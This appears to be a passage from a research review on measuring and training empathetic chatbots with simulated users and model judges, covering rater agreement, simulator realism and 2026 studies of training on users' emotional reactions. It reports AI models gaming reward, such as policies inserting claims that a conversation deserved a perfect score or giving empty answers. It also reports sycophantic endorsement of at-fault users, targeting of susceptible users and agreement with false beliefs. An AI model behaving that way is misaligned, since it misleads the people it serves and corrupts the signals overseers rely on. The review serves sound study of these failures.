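| Explores the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
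| Shifts the focus to the supporter | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Encourages the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Would make the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Would make the person feel cared for | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Expresses warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Paraphrases to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
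| Offers emotional validation | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Communicates an understanding of the person's feelings | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text. If a supporter asks the person who shouted at a friend, "What happened after that?", every reader can see the question. Readers have to infer much more to decide whether "That sounds like a lot" communicates understanding, because they have to guess what the person felt, what the supporter grasped and what the supporter meant. This is a problem for automatic scoring because understanding is much closer to the core of empathy than asking questions or giving advice.

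Disagreement between experts also limits how well any score can match them. Classical test theory treats a rating as a true value plus random error, and reliability as the share of the variation that comes from the true value. A score that captured the true value perfectly would still correlate with a single rater at no more than

ceiling = √reliability

Weighted kappa behaves much like a reliability, so it can be used to roughly estimate the highest correlation a model judge could reach with one expert's ratings. This ceiling is about 0.76 at the experts' median kappa of 0.58, and about 0.54 at the kappa of 0.29 for communicating an understanding of feelings. Averaging the ratings of three experts raises the two ceilings to about 0.90 and 0.74, because the raters' random errors partly cancel out.

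On several questions, the model seems to agree with the experts better than they agree with one another, probably because Kumar and colleagues compared the model with the median of all three experts but compared each expert with one other expert at a time. They also gave the model three examples with expert scores from each dataset, while the experts started with only a brief overview. The model's "near-expert" reliability is real, but the comparison slightly favors the model. The experts might also have agreed more with one another if they had trained together. The paper cites research on another coding scheme in which trained annotators reached a reliability of 0.73.

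The model judge's agreement was lowest on the question about dismissing emotions, with a kappa of 0.17. Kappa can be low because one rating is rare, so the figure may exaggerate the problem. Still, a developer would want a reward to penalise dismissive replies, and the evidence for the model judge is weakest on that question.

Some of the questions also overlap heavily. For eight of the nine questions in Perceived Empathy, an expert's other answers predicted more than 90% of the variation. A rubric that listed "understood", "accepted" and "cared for" as separate criteria might count one general impression three times.

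Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one chat, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everybody has. Four crowdworkers variously called it emotional validation, encouragement to say more, a sign of understanding, and dismissal. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers give supporters credit for good intentions.

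But the crowd's ratings were closer than the experts' to those of the people who had received the replies. On six of the questions in Perceived Empathy, recipients had rated their own experience, and their median agreement was 0.33 with the crowd and 0.11 with the experts. The researchers warn that recipients and crowdworkers may both give high ratings to be polite, which would inflate their agreement. Even so, a model judge that matches experts can measure expressed understanding well but perceived empathy poorly. The study also used only replies by human supporters, whereas a judge used in training has to score replies from a policy that is learning to raise the judge's scores.

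### The evidence for SAGE's emotion score

Zhang and colleagues report two correlations in support of the emotion score, and DeepSeek-V3 produced both sets of scores in each. For one, it read the simulated user's inner thoughts and rated how well they fitted 12 statements from a short version of the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory. This questionnaire about relationship quality, particularly in counselling, covers how well a helper understands the client, how much the helper respects them, whether that respect stays constant, and how sincere the helper is. The ratings correlated with the emotion score at 0.82.

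For the other correlation, DeepSeek-V3 rated the dialogue itself on how naturally the conversation flowed, how attentive the chatbot was and how deep a connection it made, using criteria written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. These ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the emotion score.

The 0.82 correlation mainly shows that the simulator is consistent with itself. DeepSeek-V3 writes the thoughts in the same step in which it sets the change in the score, so warm thoughts are unlikely to come with falling scores. The questionnaire's long history in counselling doesn't support the emotion score, because no client filled it in here. The 0.79 correlation is somewhat better evidence because the ratings come from the conversation. However, if DeepSeek-V3 overvalues a certain kind of phrase, that phrase will raise both the score and the rating, which strengthens the correlation. To check for this shared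 bias, researchers could have real people fill in the questionnaire after a conversation and compare their answers with the simulator's score for the same replies.

Zhang and colleagues did ask people about the direction of the changes. Four annotators received the same information as the simulator for 100 points in conversations, and decided whether the user's emotion score should go up or down:

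| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Simulator and an average annotator | 85.3% |
| Simulator and the majority of annotators | 90.0% |
| Between annotators | 78.5% |

The simulator agreed with the annotators more often than they agreed with one another. We can estimate how close this is to the best possible result. Suppose each case has one correct answer, and each annotator independently finds it with probability p. Two annotators then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

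p² + (1 − p)² = 0.785

This gives p ≈ 0.88, so a perfect simulator would agree with an average annotator about 88% of the time. SAGE's 85.3% is close to that.

These percentages include agreement by chance, which depends on how often the score rose. If it rose in half of cases, chance agreement is 50%, and 85.3% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.71. If it rose in 80% of cases, chance agreement is 68%, and the kappa is 0.54. In either case, the simulator usually moves the score in a direction that an outside reader finds plausible.

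The annotators also saw the simulator's thoughts and its predicted change, and judged them reasonable 89.5% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because accepting an explanation is easier than arriving at it independently.

The study didn't test the size of the changes, which matters a lot for training. Suppose one chatbot gives eight replies worth +2 and another gives eight worth +7. From a starting score of 40, the conversations end at 56 and 96. An annotator who says "up" every time agrees perfectly with both, even if the person would have felt the same after either conversation. Reducing a scale to two categories can also greatly affect measured agreement. When Kumar and colleagues compared an expert with the crowd on whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, the F1 score ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending on where they divided the seven-point scale.

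The annotators read about an invented character and predicted the character's reaction, so the study did not involve actual recipients. The annotators could all share a mistaken idea of what comforts people, and the simulator could have learned the same idea from text.

The rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 between simulators show that the order of the chatbots doesn't depend entirely on DeepSeek-V3, but they have a similar weakness. Language models learn from much of the same text, and developers train most of them to be agreeable assistants. If they all overrate polished, warm paragraphs, they will agree on a wrong ranking. Adding people might reveal this error, which a fifth model would not.

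### Simulated users are easier to deal with than real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of customer. It uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles airline bookings and shop orders, and a language model normally plays the customer. The people played the same customers in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. The people and the simulators all dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

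The simulators were wordier, more polite and readier to cooperate. GPT-4o is a typical example:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Real customers said things like "This is ridiculous", while simulators tended to suggest another approach. Simulators also gave details such as order numbers at the start, so the agent had less to find out. As a result, the agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

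To compare simulators, the researchers first calculated how closely each feature of their behaviour matched people's:

match = 2 × (smaller value) / (sum of both values) × 100

For politeness, GPT-4o's match is 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0) × 100, or about 48. The overall score averages four behavioural scores, built from many such figures, with two others that measure how closely the simulator's ratings match people's and how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match those with people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, so even the best simulator differed from people considerably more than people differed from one another.

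The results for ratings are even more relevant to a reward that uses a simulated user's feelings. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the human customers, it scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher, or about 55% of the rating scale. Its scores for willingness to use the agent again were also 0.83 points higher, but its scores for task completion were slightly lower. Overall, GPT-5.1's ratings matched human ratings about as well as the average simulator's did.

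The τ-bench reward, which an ordinary program computes, didn't agree well with the customers either. It is 1 if the database ends up in the expected state and 0 if it doesn't. Customers considered the conversation a success in 70.6% of the cases with a reward of 0, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those with a reward of 1. Some of this disagreement may come from known errors in the benchmark. Some of it is reasonable, since an agent that correctly refuses a refund may have done its job even if the customer considers the conversation a failure. The reward was also almost unrelated to how customers rated the conversation.

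The participants played assigned roles and mostly came from the English-speaking United States, and the researchers caution that the results may not carry over to open-ended social conversation. A person who wants to change a flight differs from one who feels guilty about shouting at a friend. However, according to *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026), simulators for emotional support too mainly portray cooperative people and rarely ones who resist advice or hold back what happened. To study such cases in *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026), counselling professionals played difficult help-seekers in conversations with existing support systems.

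A simulator can sound convincing in each conversation and still represent only a narrow range of people. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tested this for requests to write code or text. For each task, they took 5,000 real chatbot conversations and gave 24 simulators the real users' goals. A language model described the user's behavior in every conversation, including how they made requests, gave context and responded to answers. The researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 groups and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

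They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. To see how much real users differ among themselves, they also compared the users with other real people who had similar goals:

| Compared with the real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
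| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM-opinion, trained as a simulator | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b, trained as a simulator | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.423 | 0.608 |

On coding, even the closest simulator was about nine times as far from the real users as other people were, and on writing about twenty times as far. UserLM-8b had the best result on writing, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations. Simulators were fairly close to people in what they asked for and what background they gave. They differed more in style and in the purpose of each message, such as asking, confirming or objecting.

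Mehri and colleagues also found that most simulators behaved alike. This makes the high rank correlations between SAGE's simulators less reassuring, because models that behave alike are likely to produce similar rankings. Pairing simulators that behaved differently brought their combined range of behaviour closer to that of real users. A developer could have several models play the user in training, though the right mixture for simulating upset people might differ from the one for simulating programmers.

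How closely a simulator matches people depends on the task and the measure, so realistic behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of realistic behaviour in another. HumanLM-opinion, an 8-billion-parameter model, matched the best commercial models on coding behaviour in this study, but came last among the simulators listed in Zhou and colleagues' main results, with 46.9 out of 100. Zhou and colleagues think such specialised models struggle to follow the complicated instructions for a customer's role.

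### Training simulators to act more like people

If assistants make poor simulated users because developers have trained them to be helpful, one remedy is to train models specifically to simulate users. Simply instructing an assistant to act more like a person doesn't seem to be enough. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini about the differences they had found, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

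Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, use the idea of the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge can't tell it from a person. Their policy plays the user. It reads a real person's earlier messages and the current conversation, and writes what that person might say next. A model judge sees the result beside the person's actual message and rates from 1 to 7 which one the person wrote, with 7 meaning that it clearly prefers the policy's message. The reward is

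reward = (min(score, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 3 earns 0.33, and scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. The researchers capped the reward there because policies in early experiments had learned to write messages that the judge rated as more human than the real ones.

They then showed 360 people a user's history with one real and one generated message, and asked which was real. These are the shares of comparisons in which people picked the generated one:

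| Training of the simulator | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on real messages | 49% | 41% |
| Then a reward for similarity to the real message | 50% | 52% |
| Then the Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

A score of 50% means people can't tell generated messages from real ones. On Reddit, both the Turing reward and the simpler similarity reward brought the simulator to that level. On chat, fine-tuning alone had already done so. The further rise to 57% means people found the generated messages slightly more convincing than real ones, but it doesn't show that the imitation became more accurate. People were less accurate than the model judge Claude Sonnet 4.6 in most conditions, so fooling them is a fairly easy test.

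A simulator can also sound like a person without reacting like one. Suppose the person who shouted at a friend gets a generic reply, feels let down, and writes back "yeah i guess". A simulator trained with the Turing reward might produce exactly those words. But the Turing reward doesn't test whether the simulator can predict that the person felt let down, and a reward based on feelings depends on that prediction.

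Many of the researchers who studied τ-bench went on to train a broader simulator. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets, including forum discussions, role-play and psychological experiments. They first used these to train a base model, which had not yet been taught to be an assistant. They then used reinforcement learning to train a specialist for each of 23 tests of human-like behaviour, and trained a single model with 8 billion parameters on the specialists' best outputs. Its messages were shorter than an assistant's and contained fewer stock phrases.

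The model wasn't trained on the customer-service tasks. It scored 93.2 on how customers react to the agent, including frustration and changes of strategy, compared with 93.5 for people. It did not lead overall, because DeepSeek-V3.1 matched people's ratings, and the agent's success rate with people, slightly more closely. For a reward such as the emotion score, a simulated user's judgement of the conversation matters at least as much as its reactions in the messages.

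Training a simulator can also lead to reward hacking. In *ODYSSIM*'s training on social role-play, some policies inserted claims that the relationship deserved a perfect score, and the model judge rewarded them. This happened in roughly 20 to 25% of cases until the researchers added a detector and a penalty, which cut the rate to almost zero. On other tasks, the judge deducted points for each mistake, so policies learned to give empty answers such as "I'm fine" that contained nothing to criticise. The researchers fixed this with a rubric and rewards for matching the length and wording of real answers.

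Both projects still rely on model judges during much of their training. They make simulated users write more like real people, and they can check this against a large supply of real messages. Developers would need ratings of how real people felt after each reply to train a better emotion score, but no comparable supply of those ratings exists.

### What the dialogue does not record

When a user writes "thanks, that helps", the transcript doesn't show whether they felt understood or were politely ending the conversation. Researchers can ask them afterwards, but the answer covers only part of the reply's effect. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), chatbots that acted like a friend gave more endorsement than ones that acted like a therapist, yet people rated both as similarly helpful and desirable. A majority vote among several lay readers caught only 60% of the cases of endorsement that experts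 had confirmed. Recipients' ratings measure perceived empathy, but researchers still need to check separately what the reply did.

The effect of a reply may also depend on who the person thinks wrote it. The replies in the Perceived Empathy dataset come from an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), which found that AI can help people feel heard, but that an AI label weakens the effect. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) cites this and three other studies that found a bias against text labelled as AI-generated, but did not find one. Its participants read relationship advice from a person or an AI system, with a label that could be true or false. They rated the AI system's advice higher for overall quality, understanding and motivation to help, regardless of the label.

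The conflict may come partly from how noticeable the label was. In the 2026 experiment, 288 participants (30.93%) failed a question checking whether they remembered the task, and the researchers suspect that the label made too little impression. Reading advice meant for somebody else may also differ from receiving a reply about one's own trouble. Higher ratings also don't show that people would choose AI empathy. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) cites a study by Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), which found that people choose to receive empathy from a human even though they rate AI empathy higher.

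The interviews in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (October 2026) suggest a reason. Almost all participants described a chatbot's empathy as programmed imitation. They did not dismiss it altogether, but most thought a chatbot can't share a feeling or care about the person. For someone who believes this, the same sentence about guilt can have a different effect coming from a chatbot than from a friend. *RLVER*'s training prompt casts the policy as the user's friend, so the emotion score leaves out any trust a real user might lose on remembering that the friend is a program.

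Effects that take weeks to appear are even harder to measure with simulated users and model judges. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. At the start and end, they measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. After adjusting for daily use, participants ended slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with real people (both regression coefficients were −0.02). Every participant used a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could have caused either change.

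People who talked with the chatbot for longer tended to be lonelier, socialise less and show more dependence and problematic use, according to the summary in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). The researchers assigned people to text or voice and to different topics, but participants largely decided how long to talk, so heavy use may have made some of them lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more.

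The trial used ChatGPT and did not compare it with a model trained on a simulated user's feelings, so it can't show whether such training increases dependence. Researchers would have to give one group the model before this training, a second group the same model after it, and a third group no chatbot, then follow all three for weeks. The emotion score covers only a single conversation of at most about ten turns. If the person who shouted finds the policy so comforting that they return every evening and never call the friend, each conversation can still earn a high reward.

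## Comfort, agreement and honesty: what training on a user's reaction changes

A reply can raise a simulated user's emotion score by showing understanding or by telling the user that they did nothing wrong. If the user was at fault, the second kind of reply may comfort them, but it misleads them and makes them less likely to apologize to the person they wronged. Several experiments from 2026 measure how training for comfort changes what a model tells people who are at fault or mistaken.

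### Warmth, emotional validation, endorsement and sycophancy

Suppose we learn more about the person who shouted at a friend. The friend had cancelled dinner because her son had the flu. The user writes that they felt hurt, that a child's flu is always over in a day, and that she could easily have come. Most readers would say that the user was in the wrong. Here are four possible replies:

| Reply | Warm | Emotional validation | Endorsement | Sycophantic |
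|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm glad you told me, and I hope you two make up. Shouting at her was unfair, so I'd call and apologise." | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Disappointment is understandable after a cancelled dinner. Shouting at her was unfair." | Slightly | Yes | No | No |
| "You were not in the wrong. She cancelled." | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Correct. A child's flu is over in a day." | No | No | No | Yes |

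Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions. The first reply is warm in this sense and also names the fault. The second accepts the feeling but not the shouting. The third is a curt endorsement. The last agrees with a false belief about flu and doesn't mention who was at fault, so sycophancy can occur without either warmth or endorsement.

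Endorsement is also not always sycophantic. If the friend had cancelled to go to a better party and then lied about it, many people would side with the user. Researchers therefore need to know who was at fault before they can use a count of endorsements to judge whether a model flatters people.

### More users who want endorsement, more endorsement for everyone

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, found that 24.6% of the simulated users in RLVER's training set privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The paper calls these users validation-seeking, but "endorsement-seeking" is clearer because they want to hear more than that their feelings are understandable. The policy has no direct access to what a user wants, so it might learn to recognise these users and endorse only them, or to endorse everyone more readily.

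To find out, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and varied only the share of endorsement-seeking users between runs. They trained three models at each share of 0%, 24.6% and 50%, and one model at 12%. Every run had 100 steps, each with 32 simulated users and four conversations per user. The reward was the final emotion score, as in RLVER, but a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, played the users.

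The test used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask readers who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in half of the posts and cleared them in the other half. Each model wrote one reply to each post. In some versions of the test, the post ended with a plea to be told that the poster was not in the wrong, and in others with a request to be told directly if they were in the wrong.

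Two model judges, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, labelled each reply as endorsing the poster, challenging them or doing neither. They weren't told which model had written the reply or whether the post had included a request. Two people also labelled 150 of the replies and agreed well with each other (κ = 0.82). On the 132 replies where the two people gave the same label, the judges matched them in 97% and 96% of cases. The judges also rarely labelled a reply as an endorsement just because it was warm. Of 52 warm replies that named the poster's fault, each judge labelled only 7 as endorsements.

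The untrained model endorsed 34% of at-fault posters, and the models trained without endorsement-seeking users endorsed 34 to 36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of endorsement-seeking users in training raised the endorsement rate by 3.1 points according to Qwen3.6 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.1) and by 4.4 points according to Gemma-4 (2.8 to 5.6). Going from none of these users to half would add about 16 points by the Qwen3.6 estimate or 22 by the Gemma-4 estimate.

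Asking for honesty did almost nothing to protect at-fault posters from the rise in endorsement. In the six runs with 24.6% or 50% endorsement-seeking users, training raised endorsement by an average of 11.1 points for those who asked and 12.7 points for those who didn't. The request blocked an estimated 13% of the rise, but the confidence interval runs from −18% to 34%, so it may have blocked none. Even before training, the request lowered endorsement by only 3.7 points with one judge and 0.8 with the other.

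The researchers had chosen five runs in advance for their main test of honesty requests. All five showed a rise, though its size varied a lot:

| Model and share of endorsement-seeking users | Rise according to Qwen3.6 | Rise according to Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 24.6%, first run | 13.4 points | 16.6 points |
| Qwen, 24.6%, second run | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Qwen, 50%, first run | 10.6 | 13.0 |
| Qwen, 50%, second run | 20.9 | 25.2 |
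| Llama-3.1-8B, 50% | 19.2 | 21.8 |

The first run at 24.6% rose more than the first run at 50%, so a single run is weak evidence of the effect of a particular share. The estimate of 3 to 4 points per 10 is more reliable because it uses all ten Qwen runs. The evidence from Llama is weaker, since one Llama model trained without any endorsement-seeking users also rose by 6 points.

Models trained with more endorsement-seeking users also drifted further from the untrained model, and drift alone can change behaviour. But among models that had drifted equally far, those trained with more of these users still endorsed more. In Qwen models trained without such users, endorsement never changed by more than 3 points, however far the model had drifted. Rewording the requests gave the same result. Under a third, more lenient judge, GLM-4-9B, endorsement also rose with the share of these users, but only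 by 1.1 points for each 10-point increase.

The effect persisted when Zhang, Xie and colleagues replaced the emotion score as the reward with a judge's rating of the whole dialogue. The judge saw neither the user's profile nor the emotion score. For at-fault posters who asked for honesty, the gap between training with half and with none of these users was 13.1 points with the rating and 17.4 with the emotion score. The judge could still read how the user reacted, and its ratings correlated at 0.76 with the emotion score. An outside judge's ratings may therefore reflect the users' preferences even when its instructions don't mention agreement.

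### A lower bar with the same discrimination

A model may endorse at-fault posters more often because it has become worse at distinguishing them from posters who are not at fault, or because it distinguishes them as well as before but has a lower threshold for endorsing. Signal-detection theory measures these two changes separately.

Imagine that the model places each post on a scale according to how innocent the poster seems, and endorses every poster above a certain bar. The innocent posters are higher on average, but the two groups overlap. If each group follows a bell curve of the same width, we can calculate two quantities from the endorsement rates:

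d′ = z(rate for innocent posters) − z(rate for at-fault posters)

c = −½ × [z(rate for innocent posters) + z(rate for at-fault posters)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and higher rates give higher values. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two groups. The criterion, c, is the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two groups.

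The untrained Qwen model endorsed 61% of innocent posters and 34% of at-fault ones. Since z(0.61) is about 0.28 and z(0.34) about −0.41, d′ is about 0.69 and c about 0.07. The next two rows of this table are constructed to show what each kind of change would look like:

| Case | Innocent posters endorsed | At-fault posters endorsed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, measured | 61% | 34% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
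| Lower bar, constructed | 76% | 50% | 0.69 | −0.35 |
| Worse discrimination, constructed | 61% | 50% | 0.28 | −0.14 |

At-fault posters get 16 points more endorsement in both constructed cases. Innocent posters get more endorsement only if the bar has moved.

The experiment's results resemble the second row. Raising the share of endorsement-seeking users from zero to half lowered c by 0.46 according to Qwen3.6 and 0.69 according to Gemma-4. Discrimination rose slightly, by 0.12 and 0.06, and the second figure may be noise. At the default share of 24.6%, the three trained models endorsed between 67% and 78% of innocent posters. The drop in c also came early. With half of the users seeking endorsement, the endorsement rate for at-fault posters had reached 40 to 42% by step 30.

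A change like this can leave overall accuracy almost the same. With 500 at-fault posters and 500 innocent ones, the untrained model endorses 170 at-fault posters and fails to endorse 195 innocent ones, a total of 365 errors. In the lower-bar example, it endorses 250 at-fault posters and fails to endorse 120 innocent ones, a total of 370. The totals are similar, but in the lower-bar example 80 more errors favour the user at the expense of the other person in the story.

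The calculation assumes that the curves have equal width, and one pair of rates per model is not enough to test this. If the widths differ, moving the bar alone can change the calculated d′. The fall in c is much larger than the change in d′, so a modest difference in width would probably not reverse the conclusion, but it would matter more for the claim that discrimination improved.

### Why a policy might endorse everybody

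A policy that can't tell users apart has to choose replies that do well on average. Suppose, in a constructed example, that endorsement adds 40 points to the emotion score of a user who wants it and takes 5 points from anyone else. If 25% of users want it, endorsing everybody changes the average score by

0.25 × 40 − 0.75 × 5 = +6.25

So the policy gains by endorsing everybody, although three quarters of the users like it less. A policy that could recognise the users who want endorsement would gain more:

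| Share who want endorsement | Gain from endorsing everybody | Gain from endorsing only those who want it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −5.0 | 0 |
| 12% | +0.4 | +4.8 |
| 25% | +6.25 | +10.0 |
| 50% | +17.5 | +20.0 |

The break-even share is about 11%. The real policy didn't switch from never endorsing to always endorsing at any such threshold, presumably because the gain varies between conversations and the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move.

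Siththaranjan and colleagues predicted this kind of averaging in 2024 for preference learning in which the users' types are hidden. According to Zhang, Xie and colleagues, the theory left open what the average would look like in a model's behaviour. Their answer is that the model applies a lower bar, but its ability to discriminate between cases stays intact.

Training conditions made it hard for the policy to do anything but endorse the user. A user's opening message gave little indication of their goal. A classifier predicting the goal from that message had a balanced accuracy of 0.63, where chance is 0.5. GRPO compares only the four conversations with the same user, and the policy rarely challenged the user in any of them. If it endorses the user in all four, it can't learn from the reward that a challenge would have scored higher. During training, endorsement of users who wanted reflection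 or analysis rose from 71% to 92%.

The size of the shift may depend on how GRPO scales rewards. GRPO normally divides by the standard deviation of each group, but the researchers used a fixed scale so that a point of reward always had the same effect. In the constructed example, each user who wants endorsement then has eight times as much influence on the policy as each user who doesn't, so the 25% who want it outweigh the 75% who don't. With the usual formula, and no other differences between the conversations, every group would have equal influence and the 75% would outweigh the 25%. Real conversations differ in many other ways, so the result with ordinary GRPO should fall somewhere between the two. A controlled comparison of the two formulas would show how much the scaling matters.

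### When the policy can see what a user wants

Zhang, Xie and colleagues also trained models that were told each user's goal, either in the system prompt or in the user's first message. These models learned to adjust their endorsements to that goal. When a user's stated goal was to hear that they were not in the wrong, the models endorsed at least 96% of posters, whether or not they were at fault. With other goals, they endorsed at-fault posters less often than the untrained model did, by 5 to 31 points as judged by Qwen3.6.

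Targeting largely protected users who asked for honesty, as endorsement of them rose by only about 3.5 points. It did not protect an at-fault user who wanted endorsement, or the friend that user had shouted at. Endorsement matched who was at fault no better than in the untrained model, because the user's stated goal now determined the answer. The researchers don't propose this as a remedy, since few real users state such a goal.

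Zhang, Xie and colleagues report that in Williams and colleagues' earlier paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), a policy trained by reinforcement learning on user feedback learned to target susceptible users when their traits were visible. Together, the two results suggest that rewarding approval leads a policy to target users when it has good clues about them and to lower its standards for everyone when it has none. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have more clues than RLVER's policy, but neither result shows which pattern real users' ratings would produce.

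OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of concerns that it had made the model more sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the reversal as a sign that such problems already affect deployed systems. A version of GPT-4o from the month before the withdrawal came first in SAGE's ranking of chatbots. This alone doesn't show a connection between high SAGE scores and sycophancy, because the two versions were different and a model can score high by understanding what users want. To test for a connection, someone would have to compare both versions on posts where it is known who was at fault.

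### Released models and the tests that missed the change

If the user mix matters this much, models that other groups have released may show a similar shift. Zhang, Xie and colleagues compared seven of them with their untrained base models, and had to discard one because around a fifth of its replies broke off early. Among the other six, five endorsed at-fault posters who asked for honesty more often than their base models did, according to both judges:

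- Wang and colleagues' model trained with GRPO rose by 3.1 points according to Qwen3.6 and 5.6 according to Gemma-4.
- Both of their PPO models, with and without thinking, also rose.
- The smaller MINT model rose, but the larger one changed by −0.4 points with one judge and +2.6 with the other.
- Kardia-R1 had by far the largest rise, from 30% to 64% according to Qwen3.6.

The researchers had predicted in writing that the GRPO model and the larger MINT model would both show the effect, but the MINT model did not.

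The user mix can't directly explain the results for MINT and Kardia-R1, because neither takes its reward from a simulated user's reaction. Kardia-R1's rubric rewards empathy and support but has no penalty for endorsing someone at fault. Both this omission and the model's generated training conversations could have contributed to the rise. Each released model differs from its base in data, reward and algorithm, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

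Standard tests would not have revealed the problem to the developers. A validation measure from ELEPHANT, the benchmark that supplied the Reddit posts, changed by between −8.4 and +1.8 points on the replies from the controlled experiment. It counts most warm replies as validating even when they state the poster's fault, so it mainly measures warmth. On a general test of sycophancy, the trained Qwen models stayed within about 4 points of the untrained one. On EQBench3, 15 trained models scored between 48 and 58 and the untrained one 50.3, with no pattern by share, yet the same trained models endorsed between 6 and 25 points more at-fault posters. A test can detect this increase only if it separates at-fault users from innocent ones.

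*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested Wang and colleagues' models on more difficult simulated users, who manipulate, escalate or press for unconditional validation, following six patterns. The scoring penalises formulaic replies. In 480 conversations across eight conditions, the PPO model with thinking had a final score of 0.963, compared with 0.761 for the untrained model of the same size. None of its conversations collapsed, and it detected hidden intentions 47% more often.

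Training made the model better at improving the simulated user's emotional state, but a separate measure of how well it tracks that state barely changed (p = 0.650). S K and colleagues caution that these results describe behaviour with one family of simulators and are not evidence about inner understanding or readiness for clinical use.

The high final score is hard to interpret when a user demands agreement, because the score would rise whether the model calmed the user while keeping its own view or gave in. The audit didn't measure whether the model endorsed users who were at fault, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that the model endorses them more often.

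### What a developer could change

The results of Zhang, Xie and colleagues suggest changing the simulated users before changing the policy. A developer can report the share of simulated users who want endorsement, reduce that share, or add users whose scores rise when the policy points out a fault. The policy still tells at-fault and innocent posters apart as well as before, so more training on who is at fault would not address its lowered bar for endorsement.

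Penalties for endorsement were less reliable. When the researchers penalised endorsement of users who wanted reflection or a debate, endorsement fell in one run and rose in another, and the results of a third were mixed. A penalty that depended on the user's fault removed endorsement in one run, reduced it in another and failed in the third. The researchers therefore don't recommend either penalty. They didn't train a model with users who reward being challenged.

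It is also unclear how far the main result applies outside this setting. Nearly all of the controlled runs used one policy model and one simulator, which was also one of the two judges. The simulated users wrote in Chinese over whole conversations, while the test used single replies to English posts. A Reddit verdict is the opinion of onlookers who heard only one side. The shift also requires users whose scores rise more after endorsement than after other replies. The size of that difference may vary between simulators, and it may be smaller in real people than in any of them.

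### Does warmth itself make a model less reliable?

Endorsement concerns moral judgement, but training a model to be kind might also make it less accurate about facts. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with supervised fine-tuning instead of a reward. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

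The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions (MedQA), 8.4 on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 5.4 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia (TriviaQA). The average rise was 7.4 points, from original error rates of 4% to 35%. The rises reported in the abstract, 10 to 30 points, are larger than the average for any of the four tests.

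The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong answer as their own belief, and 12.1 when the user expressed both a wrong belief and an emotion. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

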